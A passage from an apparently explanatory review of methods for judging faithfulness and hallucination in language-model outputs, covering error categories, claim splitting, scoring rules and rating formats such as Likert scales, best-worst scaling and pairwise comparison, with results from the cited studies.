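| Finding evidence | Evidence neglect | It treats available information as missing, or loses track of a change |

Pham and colleagues derived this list from a language model's free-form criticisms of more than 30,000 faulty steps. Software grouped the criticisms into 138 clusters, and the researchers merged those into eight categories. Repeating the process with a different model produced the same eight, but the boundaries between them shifted. When the researchers sorted the second model's criticisms into the original categories, reversed reasoning dropped from about 26% of the deduction errors to 13%, mostly because more of them fell under overreaching claims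 and wrong argument readings.

Their raters also found it easier to spot an error than to categorize it. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance, pairs of raters scored 0.82 on whether a step was faithful and 0.75 on the category. The difference is modest, considering that the raters were trained in the categories and the researchers had picked reasoning on which LLM judges disagreed.

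Judging each step reveals errors that judging only the final answer would miss. Of the reasoning records with at least one unfaithful step, 49.5% still ended in the correct answer. In one record, the passage described a man who sold a used bicycle while knowing very little about its condition. The principle to be applied was that selling an item one *knows* to be defective is fraud. The model first treated the sale as fitting the principle, then stated in the next step that the seller hadn't known about the defect. The first step is still unfaithful, even though the next one corrected it. Whether that should count against the output depends on whether anyone will rely on the intermediate steps.

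Some questions don't suit this kind of judgement. Exam questions often ask which new fact would weaken an argument, so the right answer contains something that the passage does not. Pham and colleagues used a language model to filter out such questions. This filtering removed 65% of the questions from one source and contributed to a 52% cut in another.

### True additions and reasonable inferences

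Applying each scheme to the Collins clause shows how differently they treat a true fact that the source leaves out:

| Scheme | Label for "Collins stayed in orbit" |
|---|---|
| Krishna and colleagues | Error |
| Maynez and colleagues | Extrinsic hallucination |
| Rashkin and colleagues | Not attributable to the passage |
| *FaithBench* | Benign |
| Pham and colleagues | Unfaithful, as a groundedness violation |
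| Chen and colleagues | Not Mentioned, so unfaithful |
| *The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks* | Not a hallucination |

Chen and colleagues let raters look up general terms and concepts, such as what an orbit is, but raters may not use the internet to confirm claims about specific events, dates or people. In one of their examples, an answer calls Pete Docter the chief creative officer of Pixar, but the article mentions Docter without giving his job. The expected label is "Not Mentioned", even though the title is correct. This is strict, but it spares raters from deciding which unsupported facts are well known enough to accept.

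The same guidelines are more lenient about inferences. They allow raters to do arithmetic, recognize paraphrases and draw conclusions from what the article says. For example, if an article says that a company will "pick, pack, ship, and provide customer service" for products, an answer may say that the company handles fulfillment logistics.

Raters often need a little outside knowledge to judge an inference, and they don't all have the same knowledge. Rashkin and colleagues describe a source that gives the running times of *The Fellowship of the Ring* (178 minutes, in its theatrical edition), *The Two Towers* (179) and *The Return of the King* (201). The model's output gives the length of the full *Lord of the Rings* trilogy as 558 minutes, which is the correct sum. But the rater has to know that these three films make up the trilogy, and assume that the second and third times also refer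 to the theatrical editions. A fan would probably pass the claim without noticing that it depends on either, while a careful rater who had never heard of the films might fail it.

The other extreme is a guess that only sounds like an inference. In one example from Pham and colleagues' data, a model was asked where a film director had died. Its response noted that the passages didn't include this information, but still gave Rome as the answer because the film was Italian and the only Polish embassy in the passages was in Rome. The raters' rule is easy to apply here, since an embassy's location isn't evidence of where a director died.

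### Qualifiers and overstatements

A small change in wording can make a claim unfaithful. A passage in the same dataset says that almost all advances in genetic research give rise to ethical dilemmas. The model first repeated this correctly but then concluded that every advance does. This is an overreaching claim because "almost all" allows exceptions.

A summary that drops the qualifier without replacing it, as in "advances in genetic research give rise to ethical dilemmas", is harder to judge. Raters would pass it if they read it as a general tendency, but fail it if they read it as covering all advances. Summaries often drop words like "almost" and "usually", so a protocol without such an example leaves a common decision to each rater.

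Contradiction alone is also a weak standard because it misses overstatements. The article about Docter reports him saying that a fifth *Toy Story* film could end up surprising audiences. If a model wrote that the film *will* surprise audiences, a rater looking only for contradictions would have to pass the claim, since the article doesn't contradict it. It would fail under Krishna and colleagues' definition because nothing in the article implies that much certainty.

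### False sources and misleading omissions

Definitions of faithfulness generally agree that raters should judge an answer against its source even when the source is wrong. Chen and colleagues tell raters not to penalize an answer for repeating a well-known error that the article contains. Rashkin and colleagues leave the quality of the source to a separate evaluation. Raters can find it odd to approve a statement they know is false, but penalizing it would mix up the model's mistakes with the source's.

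The rule gets more complicated when a model's sources conflict. Chen and colleagues then ask raters to consider how recent and authoritative each source is. That is sensible, since an answer shouldn't fail for ignoring an outdated page. But a rater's opinion of the sources can then affect a label that is supposed to concern only what the sources say.

Omissions are the most serious gap. One passage in Pham and colleagues' dataset says that although the French had won the Battle of Borodino, the Russian army withstood the battle, which Napoleon had hoped would be decisive. Consider this summary:

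> The Russian army withstood the battle that Napoleon had hoped would be decisive.

The passage supports every word of the sentence, so a rater using any of the methods above would pass it. But a reader could easily conclude that the Russians won. One model made this mistake even though it had the full passage, and it quoted the line about withstanding the battle as evidence.

The category of evidence neglect covers only part of the problem. It applies when a model wrongly writes that information is missing. For example, one model wrote that its sources didn't mention when the Circus Maximus was built, although one of the sources did. The category doesn't cover a summary that leaves something out without saying so.

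Some definitions do include omissions. *Trust but Verify*, a survey of methods for evaluating summaries by Lamsiyah, Nourbakhsh and Schommer (2025), describes a faithful summary as one that the source supports "without adding, omitting, or contradicting information". No summary could literally meet that standard, because a summary has to omit most of its source. A workable rule needs a test of which omissions matter. One medical evaluation in Schmidtová and colleagues' survey counted missing information as an error if the gap could lead to mistakes in a patient's treatment after leaving hospital. Raters need medical knowledge to apply that rule, but it specifies what they should look for. For general summaries, evaluators could separately ask raters whether the text would mislead someone who hadn't read the source. That question would catch the Borodino case, though raters would probably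 disagree about it more often than about whether a sentence has support.

### How much the criterion changes the count

*The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks* measured what happens to the same set of answers when the definition changes. The researchers collected 900 answers that three small language models had given to general-knowledge questions. Each question came with one or more short reference answers, and the study compared two criteria for calling an answer a hallucination. Let $a$ be the model's answer, $R$ the reference answers and $c$ a claim in $a$. The symbol $\models$ means "supports", and $\neg c$ means that $c$ is false. A value of 1 marks a hallucination:

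$$y_{\text{faith}} = 1 \ \text{ if some claim } c \text{ in } a \text{ has } R \not\models c$$

$$y_{\text{fact}} = 1 \ \text{ if some claim } c \text{ in } a \text{ has } R \models \neg c, \text{ or is specific, checkable and false}$$

Under the first criterion, a claim fails if the reference doesn't support it. Under the second, a claim fails only if it contradicts the reference or is a specific detail, such as a date or name, that is wrong. If the question asks for the capital of France and the reference is "Paris", then "Lyon" fails both criteria, and so does "Paris, founded in 1887", because the date is false. The results differ for a correct answer with a correct addition, such as "Paris, which lies on the Seine". This passes the second criterion but fails the first, because the reference contains only the word "Paris".

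Raters applied only the second criterion. They compared each answer with the reference and consulted outside sources when the reference couldn't settle a claim. One rater labeled all 900 answers, and a second, who labeled 300 of them independently, agreed 90.3% of the time. The researchers then had LLM judges label the same answers, once with instructions based on each criterion. The reported error counts give the following shares of answers that each judge called hallucinations:

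| Who labeled the answers | Faithfulness criterion | Factual criterion |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 86% | 48% |
| GPT-5-mini | 71% | 44% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 49% | 44% |
| Main human rater | Not collected | 45% |

When GPT-5.4 was the rater, changing the definition of hallucination changed the label on at least 38% of the answers. It labeled 99% of the answers from one of the three models as hallucinations under the faithfulness criterion, and 59% under the factual one. A reader who saw only the 99% figure might think the model almost never gave a correct answer.

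The two sets of instructions also differed in length and detail, so the researchers tested whether this mattered, using GPT-5-mini. Adding detail to the faithfulness instructions didn't detectably improve agreement with the human labels, and shortening the factual instructions didn't detectably reduce it. Agreement depended on the criterion instead. In another test, the researchers removed the extra details from answers and had them judged again for faithfulness. The share of acceptable answers that the judge wrongly labeled as hallucinations dropped from 52.9% to 23.2%, which suggests that true additions had caused much of the difference.

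These are extreme conditions for a test of faithfulness. A one-word reference supports almost nothing, while a full article would support many of the details that models often add. The researchers say that faithfulness is often the right criterion for summaries and for answers based on documents. Their factual criterion also depends partly on the reference. Raters looked elsewhere only when the reference couldn't settle a claim, so an answer that repeated a mistake in the reference would pass, and one that corrected it would fail.

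The study also leaves open how much human labels would change, because nobody labeled the answers for faithfulness by hand. The judges differed, which is a reason not to assume that raters would all respond alike. For faithfulness, every judge had instructions to treat unsupported claims as hallucinations and not to use external knowledge. GPT-5.4 seems to have followed these almost literally, while Claude Opus 4.7 apparently accepted most of the true additions. A rater who thinks it absurd to fail a correct answer for mentioning the Seine might well accept them too.

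## Should raters judge the whole output or one piece at a time?

Raters can apply the same definition of faithfulness to a whole output, to each sentence, or to each claim within a sentence. Suppose a model writes this summary of the Apollo passage:

> Apollo 11 launched on July 16, 1969. Neil Armstrong, 38, and Buzz Aldrin, 39, were on board. They landed on the Moon two days later.

The passage says the landing came four days after the launch, so the third sentence is wrong. If raters label each sentence 1 when the passage supports it and 0 when it doesn't, the labels are 1, 1 and 0. The averaging rule gives a score of 0.67, and the all-or-nothing rule, which takes the lowest label, gives 0.

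A rater who gives one answer for the whole summary has to combine these judgements mentally. If the answer is "faithful", nobody can tell whether the rater missed the error or thought it too small to matter.

### How researchers split a text

Sentences are the simplest unit, because software can find most of their boundaries. But one sentence can contain several claims. Krishna and colleagues therefore split sentences at conjunctions and punctuation, which mostly produced clauses. They decided against judging each name and number separately because this would cost too much on long summaries.

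A language model can also rewrite the text as a list of short claims. The Apollo summary might become seven claims: the launch date, each man's presence on board, each man's age, the landing, and the time between launch and landing. Only the last is wrong, so the average rises from 67% to 86%, just as splitting a checklist question can raise a score.

Splitting has no natural stopping point. *Molecular Facts* (2024) notes that researchers rarely define an "atomic fact" rigorously, and cites a comparison in which different methods produced averages of 20.2 to 32.9 claims per biography. One of its examples, "She was a medallist at the European Athletics Championships in 1986", could be one claim or three, about the medal, the venue and the date. Two papers that report "the share of claims supported" are therefore comparable only if they split text in similar ways.

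Software can also split text badly. Zhang, Feng and Zhou (2026), in *Averaging Bias*, examined 61 "sentences" that a standard tool had cut from a mixed collection of claims, answers and summaries. They marked 33 (54%) as fragments or unclear. In three collections of ordinary summaries, the share was between 2% and 11%.

### What a split can lose

A claim such as "They landed on the Moon" is unclear on its own, so whoever splits the text must replace the pronoun or show the claim in context. Language models seem fairly good at extracting claims that make sense alone. For *Fine-Grained Uncertainty Quantification for Long-Form Language Model Outputs* (2026), two of the researchers checked 410 claims that a model had extracted from 15 outputs. All but one matched the output, 397 made sense on their own, and the model had missed only three claims. Krishna and colleagues avoided the problem by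 highlighting each clause within the full summary.

Splitting can also remove the connection between two facts. If someone reduces the last Apollo sentence to "Armstrong and Aldrin landed on the Moon", the wrong interval disappears and the summary scores 100%. Under the guidelines in *Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification* (2026), a split fails if it loses a causal, temporal, comparative or conditional relationship, or omits who said something.

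Even careful splitting misses texts that mislead through the order of their claims. Zheng, Lapata and Pan (2025), in *Long-Form Information Alignment Evaluation Beyond Atomic Facts*, give the example of Amy, whose partner Mike is violent. They break up, and Amy later goes out with John. A retelling that puts the outing first suggests that it provoked the violence. Each event happened, so a rater who checks them one by one will pass them all.

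Zheng and colleagues built a benchmark of such texts from 1,303 summaries of books and television episodes, and tested whether automated evaluators could tell them from accurate summaries. On a scale where 50 is guessing and 100 is perfect, FActScore, which checks claims separately, scored 50.5. The same language model scored 64.2 when it judged the whole text, which is still poor. The experiment didn't measure how often people would notice the deception. But raters who see only isolated claims can't notice it, which is a good reason to add one question about the whole text.

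### Do raters agree more about pieces?

Krishna and colleagues surveyed research on long summaries and found 44 papers that used human raters. In 37 of these, raters judged the whole summary at once. To test this practice, the researchers collected both whole-summary and piece-by-piece judgements on the same 120 summaries of science fiction stories and biomedical articles. The summaries in these datasets average a little over 200 words.

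Under the first protocol, three raters each gave a summary one score, on a scale of 1 to 100 for the stories and a five-point scale for the articles. Under the second, three other raters marked every clause as supported or unsupported, and each rater's score was the share of clauses they had marked as supported. The researchers converted all scores to a 100-point scale and calculated the spread (standard deviation) between the three raters' scores for each summary. The averages were:

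| Summaries | Spread with one score per summary | Spread with one answer per clause |
|---|---|---|
| Stories | 18.5 | 6.8 |
| Biomedical articles | 11.8 | 7.3 |
| Biomedical articles, with copying restricted | 11.7 | 9.3 |
| Average | 14.0 | 7.8 |

The improvement was smallest when the researchers stopped the models from copying runs of six words from the source. Raters then had to interpret more paraphrases, and probably disagreed more about individual clauses. The raters and the answer format also changed between the protocols, so the smaller unit may not have caused all of the improvement.

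### Is the smaller spread just arithmetic?

An average of many answers varies less than a single answer, even if the individual answers are no more reliable. If a rater's errors on $n$ clauses are independent and each has standard deviation $\sigma$, the standard deviation of the average is:

$$\frac{\sigma}{\sqrt{n}}$$

A small spread between raters' scores doesn't prove that their labels are good. If three raters tossed a coin for each of 30 clauses, $\sigma$ would be 0.5 and the spread between their scores would be about $0.5/\sqrt{30} = 0.09$, or 9 points. This is well below the 14.0 points for whole-summary scores, even though coin tosses contain no information about the summaries.

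However, other results from the experiment suggest that the clause labels were informative. All three raters gave the same answer on 82% of the story clauses and 74% of the biomedical ones, compared with the 25% expected if they had answered by tossing coins. These figures concern individual clauses, so averaging can't have produced them.

Krishna and colleagues also used the human scores to estimate how well automatic metrics correlate with human judgement. On the biomedical summaries, the average uncertainty in that correlation was 0.35 with whole-summary scores and 0.15 with clause labels. A narrower range of scores can't by itself explain this drop, because squeezing all the scores together would leave a correlation unchanged. The two protocols also ranked the summarization systems in the same order.

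Averaging probably still explains much of the smaller spread. Collecting more answers is a legitimate way to reduce noise, but the resulting drop in noise doesn't show that people judge a clause more reliably than they judge a summary.

### Can raters judge only some of the pieces?

Judging every clause takes a lot of work, so Krishna and colleagues used their existing labels to simulate judging only half. They kept a random half of each summary's clauses, choosing a different half for each rater. The rank correlation between the resulting scores and the full scores (Kendall's tau, where 1 means an identical order) was between 0.78 and 0.89. If we ignore ties, around nine in ten pairs of summaries stayed in the same order. Some of this agreement is automatic, because the full score includes the half they kept.

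The spread between raters rose by 30% to 40%. By the formula above, halving the number of independent answers should raise it by a factor of $\sqrt{2}$, or about 41%, and giving each rater different clauses should raise it further. The actual increase was smaller, so some of the original spread probably came from consistent differences that judging more clauses doesn't remove, such as one rater being stricter throughout. On the biomedical summaries, the advantage over whole-summary scores disappeared when raters judged 30% of the clauses or fewer.

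Judging half of a summary's clauses also saves less than half the time. Raters worked slowly through the first fifth, while they were getting to know the source, and much faster after that.

Partial judging suits averages better than all-or-nothing scores. If a summary has one bad clause and each of three raters sees a random half, the chance that none of them sees the clause is one in eight. Krishna and colleagues acknowledge that partial judging may miss problems in summaries with few errors. The older models they tested made many errors, but a better model's occasional mistakes would be easier to miss.

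### Raters can agree and still miss errors

For *STORYSUMM*, Subbiah, Ladhak and colleagues (2024) collected several sets of labels for 96 model-written summaries of amateur short stories. Three freelancers labeled every sentence, and their agreement, corrected for chance, was 0.85. Three of the researchers gave each summary a single label, and their agreement was only 0.27. They then resolved every disagreement through discussion.

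The sentence labels had far higher agreement, but the researchers found 19 unfaithful summaries that the freelancers had passed. The researchers also missed 11 that the freelancers had caught. They then merged both sets of labels with a third set, made by other freelancers who had considered possible errors suggested by GPT-4. After the researchers removed the false alarms from this third set, the merged labels identified 60 unfaithful summaries, of which the sentence labels had found only 35.

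One missed error was in a summary that said a man rejected a woman and then insulted her, when in fact his husband insulted her. A rater can easily overlook such a detail, even in a single sentence. The rule for combining answers also made the sentence labels more lenient, because a summary failed only if at least two of the three freelancers marked the same sentence.

The researchers had more expertise than the freelancers and discussed their answers, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of judging sentences instead of whole summaries. An earlier round offers a closer comparison. Four freelancers from the same website gave each summary one label and passed 64% of them, while the sentence-by-sentence raters passed 63.5%. The two groups used different rules for combining answers, but there is no sign here that judging sentences made people much stricter. Judging sentences had clearer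 advantages in consistency and in showing where the error was.

Whole-output labels can also hide disagreement. *HotelCheckSpan* (2026) found that raters could agree about whole examples but disagree about which passages contained errors. For instance, two raters might both fail a summary but object to different sentences.

### Do raters average without meaning to?

Many faithfulness benchmarks give each summary one label and count it as faithful only if every part is supported. Zhang, Feng and Zhou suspected that people don't apply this rule. Checking every sentence is demanding, so raters may rely on a general impression and pass a summary that is mostly right. The researchers call this averaging bias. Raters with this bias would pass the Apollo summary because two of its three sentences are correct.

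The benchmarks didn't supply human labels for each sentence, so Zhang, Feng and Zhou used LLM judges. Five fairly small open models, from the Qwen3, Llama 3.1 and OLMo 3 families, labeled every sentence in four benchmarks as faithful or unfaithful. For each summary, they calculated the minimum of these labels, which corresponds to the all-or-nothing rule, and the mean, then measured how strongly each correlated with the benchmark's own label. If the raters had been strict and the judges accurate, the minimum should have correlated more strongly than the mean.

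They also looked for individual errors by reviewing up to 25 summaries per benchmark by hand, choosing ones that the benchmark had labeled faithful but in which all five judges had flagged a sentence.

| Benchmark | Summaries | Judges whose mean correlated better | "Faithful" summaries flagged by all five | Flagged sentences confirmed as errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AggreFact-CNN | 1,017 | 3 of 5 | 2% | 10 of 13 |
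| AggreFact-Other | 644 | 5 of 5 | 40% | 22 of 28 |
| DiverSumm | 563 | 3 of 5 | 7% | 5 of 10 |
| HaluEval | 20,000 | 5 of 5 | 14% | 24 of 27 |

The differences in correlation were often small. With the largest judge, the correlations for the minimum and the mean were 0.39 and 0.41 on AggreFact-CNN, but 0.39 and 0.47 on HaluEval.

Errors by the judges could produce the same pattern even if raters were strict. One false alarm in a three-sentence summary changes the minimum from 1 to 0 but lowers the mean only to 0.67. The researchers calculated the judge error rate at which the mean would correlate with strict raters' labels as well as the minimum. That rate was 17.5% of sentences on AggreFact-CNN and 32.2% on AggreFact-Other. On the other two benchmarks, the minimum would do better at any error rate below 50%.

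To estimate the judges' actual error rates, they labeled the sentences in 25 summaries from each benchmark, 492 sentences in all. The judges were wrong on between 10% and 29% of the usable sentences, and every estimate fell below its threshold. But the samples were small, with 28 usable sentences from AggreFact-Other. According to the paper's text, the 95% confidence intervals also stay below the thresholds, but in its detailed results the intervals cross the thresholds for all five judges on AggreFact-CNN and for three on AggreFact-Other. The calculation also assumes that a judge's errors are independent and that false alarms are as likely as misses.

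The manual review is more convincing about the labels themselves. The researchers confirmed 61 of the 78 flagged sentences as errors. In one case, a summary said a football team had won consecutive matches against Arsenal and West Brom, but the source supported only the win over West Brom. Because the researchers reviewed only summaries that every judge had flagged, these figures don't show how common such errors are overall.

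They also don't show that raters were averaging, because a strict rater who overlooks an error gives the same label as a lenient rater who forgives it. Some of the labels never came from an overall human judgement. HaluEval has the clearest statistical result, but it can't show how people judge whole summaries because it treats the original news summaries as faithful and uses ChatGPT to write unfaithful ones. Many labels in the two AggreFact collections began as judgements about specific phrases or claims, which benchmark builders later converted into one label per summary.

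Another problem with AggreFact-Other is that, for two of the five judges, the *highest* sentence label correlated better with the benchmark's label than the mean did. One faithful sentence doesn't make a summary faithful, so something other than averaging probably affects the result.

The mixed results on AggreFact-CNN and DiverSumm don't rule out averaging either. In a simulation based on DiverSumm, the minimum and the mean correlated equally well when 40% of the labels followed an averaging rule, so the test can miss a substantial bias.

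Zhang, Feng and Zhou repeated the analysis within sentences, using two datasets in which people had labeled 10,270 sentences. Using human labels avoids HaluEval's problem. A language model split each sentence into about five claims, and the mean claim score correlated better with the human labels than the minimum did, for all five judges on both datasets. However, when the researchers reviewed 20 sentences that people had passed but every judge had flagged, they confirmed errors in only nine. False alarms affect the minimum most, so they may explain some of the difference.

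One of the nine confirmed cases was a sentence that cited Resolution 20-0386 instead of 21-0386, the number in the source. Raters can evidently pass a sentence with a wrong number even when they judge sentences separately.

A more direct test would be to have the same raters label each sentence and then the whole summary. If they marked a sentence as unsupported but still passed the summary, they would be averaging. For now, a "faithful" label for a whole output is best read as "no serious problem noticed". Researchers who need the all-or-nothing rule should collect a label for each piece and apply the rule themselves.

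### Which rule to use

The all-or-nothing rule suits outputs that people will use without checking. If a hospital gives patients a summary of their medication, one wrong dose matters more than all the correct sentences. But the rule is harder on long outputs, so a model could look less faithful simply because it writes more. If each sentence has an independent 98% chance of being supported, a three-sentence summary passes 94% of the time and a 15-sentence summary only 74%.

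The averaging rule is usually better for comparing models, especially when most outputs contain an error. *A Tale of Evaluating Factual Consistency* (Zhong and Litman, 2025) scored automated evaluators against both kinds of label on four sets of long summaries. Errors were common in one set, the machine-written part of Krishna and colleagues' data. There, the all-or-nothing rule puts a summary with one bad clause in the same group as a summary with twenty.

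Which evaluator looked better depended on whether summaries were judged whole or clause by clause. INFUSE, a specialized fact-checking method, was better than GPT-4o at separating error-free summaries from the rest (96.5 against 84.4, where 50 is guessing). But GPT-4o's scores correlated more strongly with the share of supported clauses (0.88 against 0.72). Zhong and Litman favor this share over pass-or-fail labels for evaluating long summaries.

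Averages also have a weakness, because padding raises them. Adding seven supported sentences to the Apollo summary would raise its score from 67% to 90% without correcting the landing date. Researchers who keep the individual answers can report both scores, along with the number of unsupported claims.

### Should some pieces count for more?

An ordinary average treats a wrong age and a wrong landing date as equally bad. Researchers could instead give each piece a weight $w_i$ and calculate the score from its label $s_i$:

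$$\frac{\sum_i w_i s_i}{\sum_i w_i}$$

If the Apollo user were making a timeline, the third sentence might count three times as much as each of the others. The score would then fall from 67% to 40%.

Krishna and colleagues weighted every clause equally, but acknowledged that some may matter more. In medical summaries, for example, statements about the patients, the treatment and the outcome are critical. The Pyramid method gives more weight to information that appears in more human-written summaries of the same source. This requires several such summaries, and it measures what writers usually include, which may differ from the information that would cause harm if wrong.

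As with checklists, somebody has to choose the weights, and researchers who choose them after seeing the labels could favor one model, even unintentionally. It may be simpler to list the critical claims in advance, require all of them to pass, and average the scores for the rest.

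## Should raters give labels, scores or comparisons?

After deciding how much text raters will judge at a time, researchers must choose what kind of answer raters will give. They could ask any of the questions below about the three-sentence Apollo summary, which wrongly put the landing two days after the launch. The last column shows how many of the 64 hallucination evaluations surveyed by Schmidtová and colleagues used each format. Two others used a different format, and two didn't name one.

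| Format | Sample question | Evaluations |
|---|---|---|
| Category label | Does the passage support everything in this summary? (Yes or no) | 28 |
| Likert scale | How faithful is this summary, from 1 (not at all) to 5 (completely)? | 14 |
| Marking spans | Highlight any words that the passage doesn't support. | 12 |
| Pairwise choice | Which of these two summaries is more faithful, or are they about equal? | 5 |
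| Continuous score | Move the slider to show how faithful this summary is, from 0 to 100. | 1 |
| Best-worst scaling | Which of these four summaries is the most faithful, and which is the least? | Not counted separately |

### What each format can establish

Only labels directly give a failure rate, such as "12% of summaries contain an unsupported claim", but they don't record how bad the failures are.

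A score records degree, but only if raters agree on what each point means. Two raters might notice the same mistake in the Apollo summary and still score it differently. One might take off a point per error and give it a 4, while the other might consider any false statement serious and give it a 2. In *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* (2026), a study of aesthetic judgements, one rater's scores averaged 2.30 out of 5 and another's averaged 3.65. The share of each rater's scores that were either 1 or 5 ranged from 10% to 81%.

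A slider has finer steps but the same problem. In *Internal, Verbalised, and Perceived Confidence in Multilingual LLMs* (2026), raters judged how confident an AI's answer sounded using two sliders, one for the lowest plausible figure and one for the highest. This at least lets raters show when they are unsure.

People also disagree with their own earlier ratings. *ConSiDERS-The-Human Evaluation Framework* (Elangovan, Liu and colleagues, 2024) cites research on recommendation systems in which 65% of users changed a rating when asked again after a short interval. Ratings in the middle of the scale were less stable than those at the ends.

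Comparisons don't need a shared scale, but they don't show whether either output is faithful. If a rival summary repeated the wrong landing date and also invented a fourth astronaut, every careful rater would choose the original, even though its date is wrong. *SciArena* (2025), a website where researchers compare AI answers to scientific questions, partly solves this by letting users vote "both bad", which they did in 587 of 20,832 votes.

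The number of comparisons also grows quickly if raters compare every pair, because $n$ outputs make $n(n-1)/2$ pairs. Eight outputs make 28 pairs, and 100 make 4,950. Best-worst scaling needs fewer answers. Kiritchenko and Mohammad (2017) point out in *Best-Worst Scaling More Reliable than Rating Scales* that picking the best and worst of four items settles five of the six pairs. If A is best and D is worst, only the order of B and C remains unknown.

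Marked spans show where the error is, which helps anyone correcting it. But raters rarely mark exactly the same words. Suppose one rater highlights "two" in the Apollo summary and another highlights "two days later". They have found the same error, but only 3 of the 14 characters marked by either rater were marked by both, an intersection over union of 21%. *LLMs as Span Annotators* (2025) explains that common agreement statistics such as Cohen's kappa don't apply because they need a fixed list of units, whereas raters who mark spans create their own.

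Measured agreement on spans can be very low. In *Real-World Summarization* (2025), two groups of people marked errors in hotel summaries. Their F1 agreement, where 1 is a complete match, was 0.28 to 0.34 for overlap alone and 0.11 to 0.20 when the type of error also had to match. For *UCSC at SemEval-2025 Task 3* (2025), a team entering a hallucination-detection contest marked the English practice examples themselves, and their average intersection over union with the official labels was 0.43. The team suspected that they had used different guidelines and lacked the exact reference texts, so the figure reflects more than the difficulty of choosing where a span ends.

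### Likert scales against best-worst scaling

Tang, Fabbri and colleagues (2021), in *Investigating Crowdsourcing Protocols for Evaluating the Factual Consistency of Summaries*, tested whether rankings are more reliable than scores for judging faithfulness. They took 100 articles from each of two news datasets and had four models summarize each article. Crowdworkers either scored each of the four summaries from 1 to 5 or chose the most and least consistent. Three people judged each set of summaries.

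The researchers also tried extending the Likert scale to 10 points. In another variation, raters who had chosen the best and worst summaries also scored the difference between them on a three-point scale.

In the table, "agreement" is Krippendorff's alpha, which corrects for chance and equals 1 when agreement is perfect. "Stability" is the correlation between the models' results on one half of the answers and their results on the other half.

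| Format | CNN/DailyMail agreement | CNN/DailyMail stability | XSum agreement | XSum stability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Likert, 1 to 5 | 0.04 | 0.46 | 0.22 | 0.93 |
| Likert, 1 to 10 | 0.13 | 0.51 | 0.30 | 0.95 |
| Best-worst | 0.16 | 0.88 | 0.25 | 0.90 |
| Best-worst, with size of difference | 0.29 | 0.92 | 0.31 | 0.93 |

Best-worst scaling was much better on CNN/DailyMail, but the two basic formats were about equally good on XSum. Tang and colleagues think this is because nearly all the CNN/DailyMail summaries were fairly faithful. Raters mostly gave them 4 or 5 on the five-point scale, and the four models' average scores differed by less than 0.16 points. When 43 workers repeated their ratings a week later, their scores changed by an average of 0.92 points, so it isn't surprising that the scale didn't separate the models well. On XSum, where the summaries varied more, the models' averages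 differed by 0.64 points.

One reason for caution is that, with only four models, each stability figure presumably rests on four pairs of numbers. Another is that chance could explain nearly all of the gap in disagreement between the two methods on CNN/DailyMail, though not the larger gap on XSum. Tang and colleagues report that raters gave different answers about 75% of the CNN/DailyMail summaries with best-worst scaling and 88% with the five-point scale. But best-worst scaling has only three possible results for a summary (best, worst or neither), so three people answering at random would differ on 84% of summaries, compared with 96% on a five-point scale if they used every point equally often.

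Best-worst scaling also forces raters to name a worst summary when all four are faithful. They may then choose the most clumsily written one, and if they all choose the same one, their agreement will be high. The experiment measured how consistent the answers were, not whether they were correct.

### Are preferences better than single ratings?

Developers often train models on preferences because they expect preferences to be more reliable than ratings. Dsouza and Kovatchev (2025), in *Sources of Disagreement in Data for LLM Instruction Tuning*, found no evidence that they are. They gave 33 graduate students 720 conversations, each with two possible outputs. The students scored every output from 1 to 5. At a different time, the same students chose the better output in each pair, or neither, and said how much better it was. Two students judged each item.

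Chance-corrected agreement was 0.48 for the single ratings and 0.43 for the preferences that included their strength. When the researchers inferred each student's preferred output from the ratings, agreement was 0.38 for these inferred preferences and 0.40 for the direct ones.

This doesn't necessarily conflict with Tang and colleagues' results. The students spread their ratings fairly evenly across the five-point scale, so the outputs probably varied in quality, as the XSum summaries did. Also, Dsouza and Kovatchev deliberately left "quality" undefined, so their result may not apply to a narrower question about faithfulness.

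Changing the format did change individual answers. A student's direct preference matched the one implied by their ratings only 60% of the time. In most of the other cases, one of the two answers was a tie, but in 12% the student had given the higher rating to the output they later rejected. The two formats also produced strong disagreement on mostly different items. An item that looks ambiguous may therefore be hard to judge only in the format the researchers chose.

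### Marking errors while comparing

Raters can also compare outputs and mark errors at the same time. Song, Riley and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Enhancing Human Evaluation in Machine Translation with Comparative Judgment* with professional translators, who check a text against its source much as faithfulness raters do. The same three translators judged each translation in three ways: marking errors in one translation at a time, marking errors in two translations side by side, and choosing the better of two without marking anything.

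The researchers converted all the answers into "A is better", "B is better" or "equal" to make the agreement figures comparable. For English to German, Krippendorff's alpha was 0.23 with single translations, 0.36 with side-by-side marking and 0.24 with choices alone. For Chinese to English, the figures were 0.22, 0.25 and 0.24, in the same order. Choices alone therefore improved agreement very little, and the only large improvement came from combining comparison with error marking for English to German.

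Side-by-side marking had a clearer effect on fairness. When two Chinese-to-English translations shared an error, raters who saw them separately marked it consistently 27% of the time, compared with 68% for raters who saw them together. Under the separate format, a system could easily lose points for an error that went unmarked in its rival's translation. Choosing the better translation without marking errors cost about a third less than marking errors in single translations, and Song and colleagues found that all three formats produced fairly stable system rankings.

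### Yes or no against a score

For constraints, the best direct evidence favors a simple label. In *Towards Better Evaluation of Instruction-Following*, Skopek, Aralikatte and colleagues (2023) collected 900 outputs that three models wrote in response to instructions about short documents. At least three raters judged whether each output followed the instruction, then scored how strictly it did so from 1 to 5.

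Krippendorff's alpha was 0.54 for the yes-or-no question and 0.11 for the score. When the researchers calculated it separately for each instruction and averaged the results, the figures were 0.62 and 0.32. The comparison isn't exact, because the calculation counts all yes-or-no disagreements equally but gives more weight to score disagreements when the scores are further apart. Still, the difference is large, and the same people judged the same outputs.

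Both questions put the three models in the same order, so either would have been enough to pick the best model. But they give different impressions of how good that model, GPT-3.5, was. Raters said it followed the instruction 94% of the time, while its average score, converted to a 100-point scale, was only 74.

### Time and cost

Popp, Keck and colleagues (2025), in *Which Method(s) to Pick when Evaluating Large Language Models with Humans?*, compared four formats using eight short answers to a workplace question. They deliberately picked one good and one bad answer from each of four models. Five people used each format. The researchers then estimated how many participants a proper comparison of the four models would need, and what it would cost at €12 an hour.

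| Format | Average time | Participants needed | Estimated cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five-point rating | 26 minutes | 32 | €169 |
| Yes, no or don't know | 33 minutes | 382 | €2,492 |
| Best-worst scaling | 38 minutes | 285 | €2,179 |
| Every pair | 61 minutes | 299 | €3,673 |

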